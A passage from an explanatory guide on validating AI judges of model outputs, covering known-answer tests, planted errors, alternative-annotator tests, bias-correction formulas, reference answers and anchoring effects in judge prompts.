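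With both sets of labels, a developer can also check whether people deferred to the judge. Suppose a labeller switches to the judge's verdict on 10 items after reading its reasons. A second expert, who has not seen the judge's output, can then choose between the old and new label for each item without knowing which is which. If the expert picks the new label nine times, the judge's reasons probably helped the labeller correct real mistakes. If the expert picks it five times, the switches did not clearly improve the labels.

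### Known answers

If people and an AI judge make the same mistake, comparing their labels will not reveal it, but testing the judge on items with known answers can. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make such items from any set of questions that a program can mark.

1. A strong model answers each question several times.
2. The program marks the answers.
3. The researchers keep the questions that the model answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.
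4. They pair a right answer with a wrong one and ask the judge to choose.

Because one model writes both answers, their style offers few clues about which is correct. The wrong answers also contain mistakes that a strong model really makes. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to make 350 pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They dropped answers that the program had rejected only for their format, since a judge might have identified these as wrong from the format without checking the content.

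The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0% under this rule, compared with about 50% if it saw each pair once in random order. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25%.

In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Those scores are out of date, but a developer can repeat the procedure with a newer model and harder questions. The pairs may be unusually difficult to judge for the model that wrote the answers, so a model other than the judge should write them if possible.

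### Planted errors and swaps

Essays and advice have no answer key, but a developer can test a judge on them by having an expert add one mistake to a good answer and record what it is. The judge should give the altered version a lower grade, and its reasons should name the mistake. The test should also include harmless edits, as Chen and colleagues' study did, because otherwise a judge that marked down every edited answer would pass.

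Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a low detection rate is stronger evidence against a judge than a high rate is in its favor. Planted errors can also test the people who review the judge's rationales. If reviewers approve rationales that don't mention a planted error, their approval of other rationales deserves less weight.

Tests that swap the order of two answers, or irrelevant cues such as their dates, need no labels, so a developer can run them on every item in the sample.

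### A control for approval

A developer who still wants to use approval as evidence can test how informative it is. For each item, the judge's model writes a second rationale, of similar length, for the opposite verdict. Each reviewer sees one of the two rationales, chosen at random, and the verdict it supports, without being told whether the judge gave that verdict.

If reviewers approve 85% of the judge's real rationales and 80% of rationales for the opposite verdicts, the 85% means very little. Approval is informative only to the extent that the two rates differ.

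A large gap would not prove that the judge is accurate, because a model may argue better for the side it chose. The control therefore works best on items with known answers or independent labels. The developer can then check whether reviewers reject the judge's reasons and approve the reasons for the opposite verdict when the judge is wrong.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this control on an AI judge. The closest experiment may be by Palta and colleagues, but its participants rated the answers instead of approving the arguments.

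Other research gives some reason to expect a small gap. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read AI answers with explanations and rated their confidence that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would be more confident in the right one only about 59–60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' own confidence scores did better, at about 75–78%. The study used older models answering questions, so the figures for a current judge's rationales could differ.

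### Can the judge replace a labeller?

An agreement rate does not show whether a judge is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge with individual human labellers. The test needs at least three labellers and about 50 to 100 items.

Suppose a company wants an AI judge to decide whether its support chatbot's answers are correct. Ana and two other experts each label the same 100 answers. For each answer, the company checks whether Ana's label or the judge's better matches the other two experts' labels. Ana does better on 18 answers, the judge does better on 10, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Ana on 82% of the answers, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 90%.

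The judge is a little worse than Ana, but far cheaper. Calderon and colleagues therefore allow it a margin, ε, and test whether

ρ(judge) > ρ(Ana) − ε,

where each ρ is one of these percentages. They use a margin of 0.2 when the labellers are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, whose labels cost less. With the expert margin, the judge has to beat 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Its 0.82 is far enough above that to make chance an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.01). With a margin of 0.1 it would have to beat 0.80, and the same result would not be convincing (p ≈ 0.35).

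The company repeats the test for the other two experts and corrects for having run three tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts. The outcome depends on the margin, so the company should choose it before looking at the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with six models that are now old. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. When the prompt included four worked examples, two models passed on samples from SummEval. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape, which is another reason to report subgroups separately.

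The test requires the same people to label all the items, but Omar and colleagues' version does not. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement among the three labels falls. By default, they allow disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may grow by 0.04, so agreement with the model's label included may fall to 0.56.

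Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed the test in 35% of the 201 combinations tried, and in 47% when each model used the prompt that suited it best. About 100 items were often enough for the test. A developer who tries several prompts should use some items to choose a prompt and others to run the test, because the best of several results is partly due to luck.

Both tests treat the labellers' shared opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between labels, the best possible judge under their test always returns the majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

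### Modelling where the judge differs from people

The same company now compares two chatbots. In a large sample, people pass 50% of chatbot A's answers and 90% of chatbot B's, while the judge passes 60% and 84%. Dubois and colleagues would fit a regression model to such data, which for pass-or-fail verdicts could be

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁J + β₂B + β₃JB.

J is 1 for the judge's verdicts and 0 for people's, and B is 1 for chatbot B and 0 for chatbot A. β₁ measures how much more generous the judge is than people toward chatbot A, and β₁ + β₃ measures this difference for chatbot B.

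People's odds of passing an answer from A are 1 to 1, and the judge's are 1.5 to 1, so β₁ is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. This means the judge passes A's answers too often. For B, people's odds are 9 to 1 and the judge's are 5.25 to 1, so the difference in log odds is about −0.54, and the judge passes B's answers too rarely.

A simpler model without the last term would largely average the two differences, and their average is −0.07. Dubois and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what size of difference is too small to matter, and mention ±0.18 as a common choice on this scale. The average falls within that range, but both separate differences fall well outside it.

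The approach is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single estimate. The judge counts as equivalent to people only if every value in the range is small enough. Developers can add terms for answer length, each labeller's strictness and each item's difficulty. The statistical model can then separate a judge's bias from the habits of one unusually strict labeller.

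A simpler explanation for this pattern than favouritism toward A is that the judge may make errors at the same rates on both chatbots, passing 30% of wrong answers and rejecting 10% of right ones. Because Chatbot A gives many wrong answers, the judge would wrongly pass more of its answers than it wrongly rejects, which raises A's score. Chatbot B gives few wrong answers, so wrong rejections would outnumber wrong passes and lower its score.

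### Correcting the judge's average

If a developer knows those two error rates, simple algebra recovers the true score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Let *p* be the share of answers that the judge passes, *q₁* the share of right answers that it passes, and *q₀* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected score is

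θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose experts have labelled 200 of chatbot A's answers, 100 as right and 100 as wrong. The judge passed 90 of the right ones and rejected 70 of the wrong ones, so *q₁* is 0.9 and *q₀* is 0.7. It then graded 10,000 answers from each chatbot and passed 60% of A's. A's corrected score is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%.

A simpler correction is to subtract the judge's average error. In the labelled sample, the judge passed 60% of the answers and people passed 50%, so the company could take ten points off every score. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combines many AI labels with a few human ones. If all the human labels come from chatbot A, the correction works for A but fails for B.

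| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 50% | 90% |
| Judge's score | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's score minus ten points | 50% | 74% |
| Score corrected with the two error rates | 50% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it remains valid when the share of right answers changes. However, it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. If B's wrong answers are subtler than A's, the judge will probably pass more of them, and the company will need labels for some of B's answers too.

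The correction also shows how uncertain the score is. With 10,000 graded answers, the usual 95% confidence interval around the judge's 60% is narrow, from 59% to 61%, but the true score is far outside it. Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from about 41% to 59%. Having the judge grade a million more answers would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 human labels.

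In this example, the 200 human labels alone give an interval of about 43% to 57% for chatbot A. Subtracting the judge's average error narrows this only slightly, to 44% to 56%. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge adds precision, and this judge is not accurate enough, so the company would learn more from the human labels alone than from their formula. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI on occupational tasks, also found only a small gain in precision from adding judges' scores to human ratings.

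Ignoring a judge's bias is still worse than correcting for it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods for estimating how often one model's answers beat another's. When the judge was substantially biased, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about as often as they should. Correction is needed even when the judge and people agree closely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that by many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect.

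### What a correct reference answer changes

All of these methods need sound human labels, and both people and AI judges label better when they have a correct answer to compare with. Krumdick and colleagues first had five judge models answer the benchmark questions. The models then judged other answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by an expert. The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices between a right and a wrong answer matched the experts' verdicts, measured by kappa.

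| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a correct reference answer, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer itself. With an expert's answer, it judged almost as well on the questions it couldn't answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one.

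The reference answer given to a judge has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges averaged 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.69 with an expert's answer. When people edited the expert's answers to make them wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. It fell less, to 0.50, when the reference came from an unrelated question, apparently because such a reference did not mislead the judges.

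Wrong references occur in practice too. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Checking the references once improves every verdict that relies on them, whereas checking a rationale helps with only one verdict.

Newer models can answer far more of these questions, so the problem will appear on harder ones, where developers are less likely to have a verified answer.

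### When human labels are weak

An AI judge may match people's labels poorly because the labels are flawed. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) compared each analysis with the court's own reasoning and scored how thoroughly it covered four legal steps, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

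Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters. The judges agreed with one another much more (0.41) than the students did (0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The students' agreement was only 0.09, so an average of three students' scores is mostly noise. By a standard approximation, even a judge that perfectly tracked the students' shared opinion would correlate with their average at only about 0.5. The best judge's correlation of 0.33 is less disappointing given that limit, though the judges may also have shared a bias of their own.

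Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of scores. Nearly all the analyses were fairly good, and 87% of the students' scores were within one point of each other. But if most scores are 4 or 5, people's scores will usually be that close even when they disagree about which analyses are better.

On average, the students and judges did rank the three prompts that the researchers had given GPT-5.4 in the same order, with a legal expert's prompt first, one based on the court's official guide second, and a basic prompt last. The scores may therefore be good enough to compare prompts, even though they are little help in assessing any single analysis.

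Adding more labellers is an expensive way to fix labels this weak. By the same approximation, it would take the average of about 40 people's scores per item to reach a reliability of 0.8, compared with four if their agreement were 0.5. A developer would usually do better to clarify the scoring guide and include some clearly poor answers, so that the answers vary more in quality.

### Items with several defensible ratings

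Clearer instructions will not settle every disagreement. One of Duolingo's labels was "adult", and a sentence about driving suggests an adult speaker in some countries but not in those where teenagers may drive. Gao and colleagues settled such cases with shared rules, which made the labels more consistent but did not prove that other readings were wrong.

Whether to settle a disagreement between labellers depends on what the labels are for. Omar and colleagues distinguish projects that need one target for each item, such as training a model, from projects that study people's different perspectives. Their main test suits the first kind. It compares the model with all the labellers at once, so a model can pass while matching a smaller group of them badly. For the second kind, they propose running the test separately within each group, such as an age group, if the labels record who belongs to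 it.

Another way to handle such items is to ask labellers for a range of scores. Before seeing the judge's score, each labeller gives their own score and marks any others they would accept. Someone might give an essay 7 out of 10 and accept 6 or 8. If the judge gives it an 8, the labeller has already accepted that score without being influenced by the judge. The experts in Patel and colleagues' study approved scores far from their own, but they had not said beforehand which scores they would accept.

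A judge can look good just because labellers accept a wide range of scores. If they accept three scores out of ten, a judge that picks scores at random will fall within their range 30% of the time. The developer should compare the judge's rate with that figure and with how often one labeller's score falls within another's range. Lee and colleagues' correction would also need changes, since it assumes that each answer has one right label.

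### Using a second model to check the judge

Some developers have another AI model review the first judge's scores. This is an independent check only if the second model cannot see those scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a low score that supposedly came from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had chosen that score at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell the most, by 0.71 points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41.

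Seeing an earlier verdict also made GPT-4.1 less likely to correct errors. The researchers used 441 messages that people had checked for compliance with a company's rules. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that another model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it wasn't shown the wrong label, but only 11% when it was. In a second test, the researchers attached false labels to messages that the other model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly without seeing a label, but switched to the false label on 17 of them (10%) when shown it.

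The prompts with earlier scores also included an attempt number, so those scores may not account for the whole effect. In a closer analysis of one task, GPT-4.1's scores dropped by about the same amount whatever the earlier score was, so the presence of an earlier evaluation may have mattered more than its value.

Telling the model to ignore the earlier evaluation prevented the loss of accuracy in the second compliance test but did not reduce the drop in scores on a summarization task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. The simplest solution is to leave earlier scores and labels out of the prompt.

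A model's own earlier answers can have a similar effect. When Arunkumar V asked an AI judge several questions about an explanation in one prompt, the judge's rating of overall quality distinguished useful advice from useless advice very well (0.94, where 0.5 is chance). The figure fell to 0.89 when the judge rated quality in a separate prompt. Part of the higher figure had come from an earlier question about whether the advice would work. Developers who want separate measurements should therefore use a separate prompt for each one.

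### Reading rationales to find faults

Reading rationales is still an efficient way to find faults in a rubric or prompt. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to decide whether sentences dealt with serious themes, such as illness or crime. In 76% of cases, its rationale discussed the example in the prompt instead of the sentence it was supposed to label. Reading five randomly chosen rationales would almost certainly have revealed this problem, whereas a low accuracy score would have shown only that something was wrong.

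Annotators at Duolingo also noticed that models relied too much on single words. For example, a model might label a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody else's "mom". The developer can fix such mistakes by adding a rule to the prompt. Duolingo writes rules that both people and models can follow, so when an expert changes one, human annotators and the AI labeller both get the update.

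Reviewers validating an AI judge should look for faults instead of giving general approval. When asked a broad question, reviewers miss too many faults, as Arunkumar V found with AI reviewers. More specifically, they can be asked which rubric rule the judge applied, whether the passage it mentions exists, and whether it judged the right text.

One confirmed fault justifies changing the prompt, so this work doesn't need a random sample or an approval rate. After the change, the developer has to measure the judge again on new items, because the old ones influenced the prompt.
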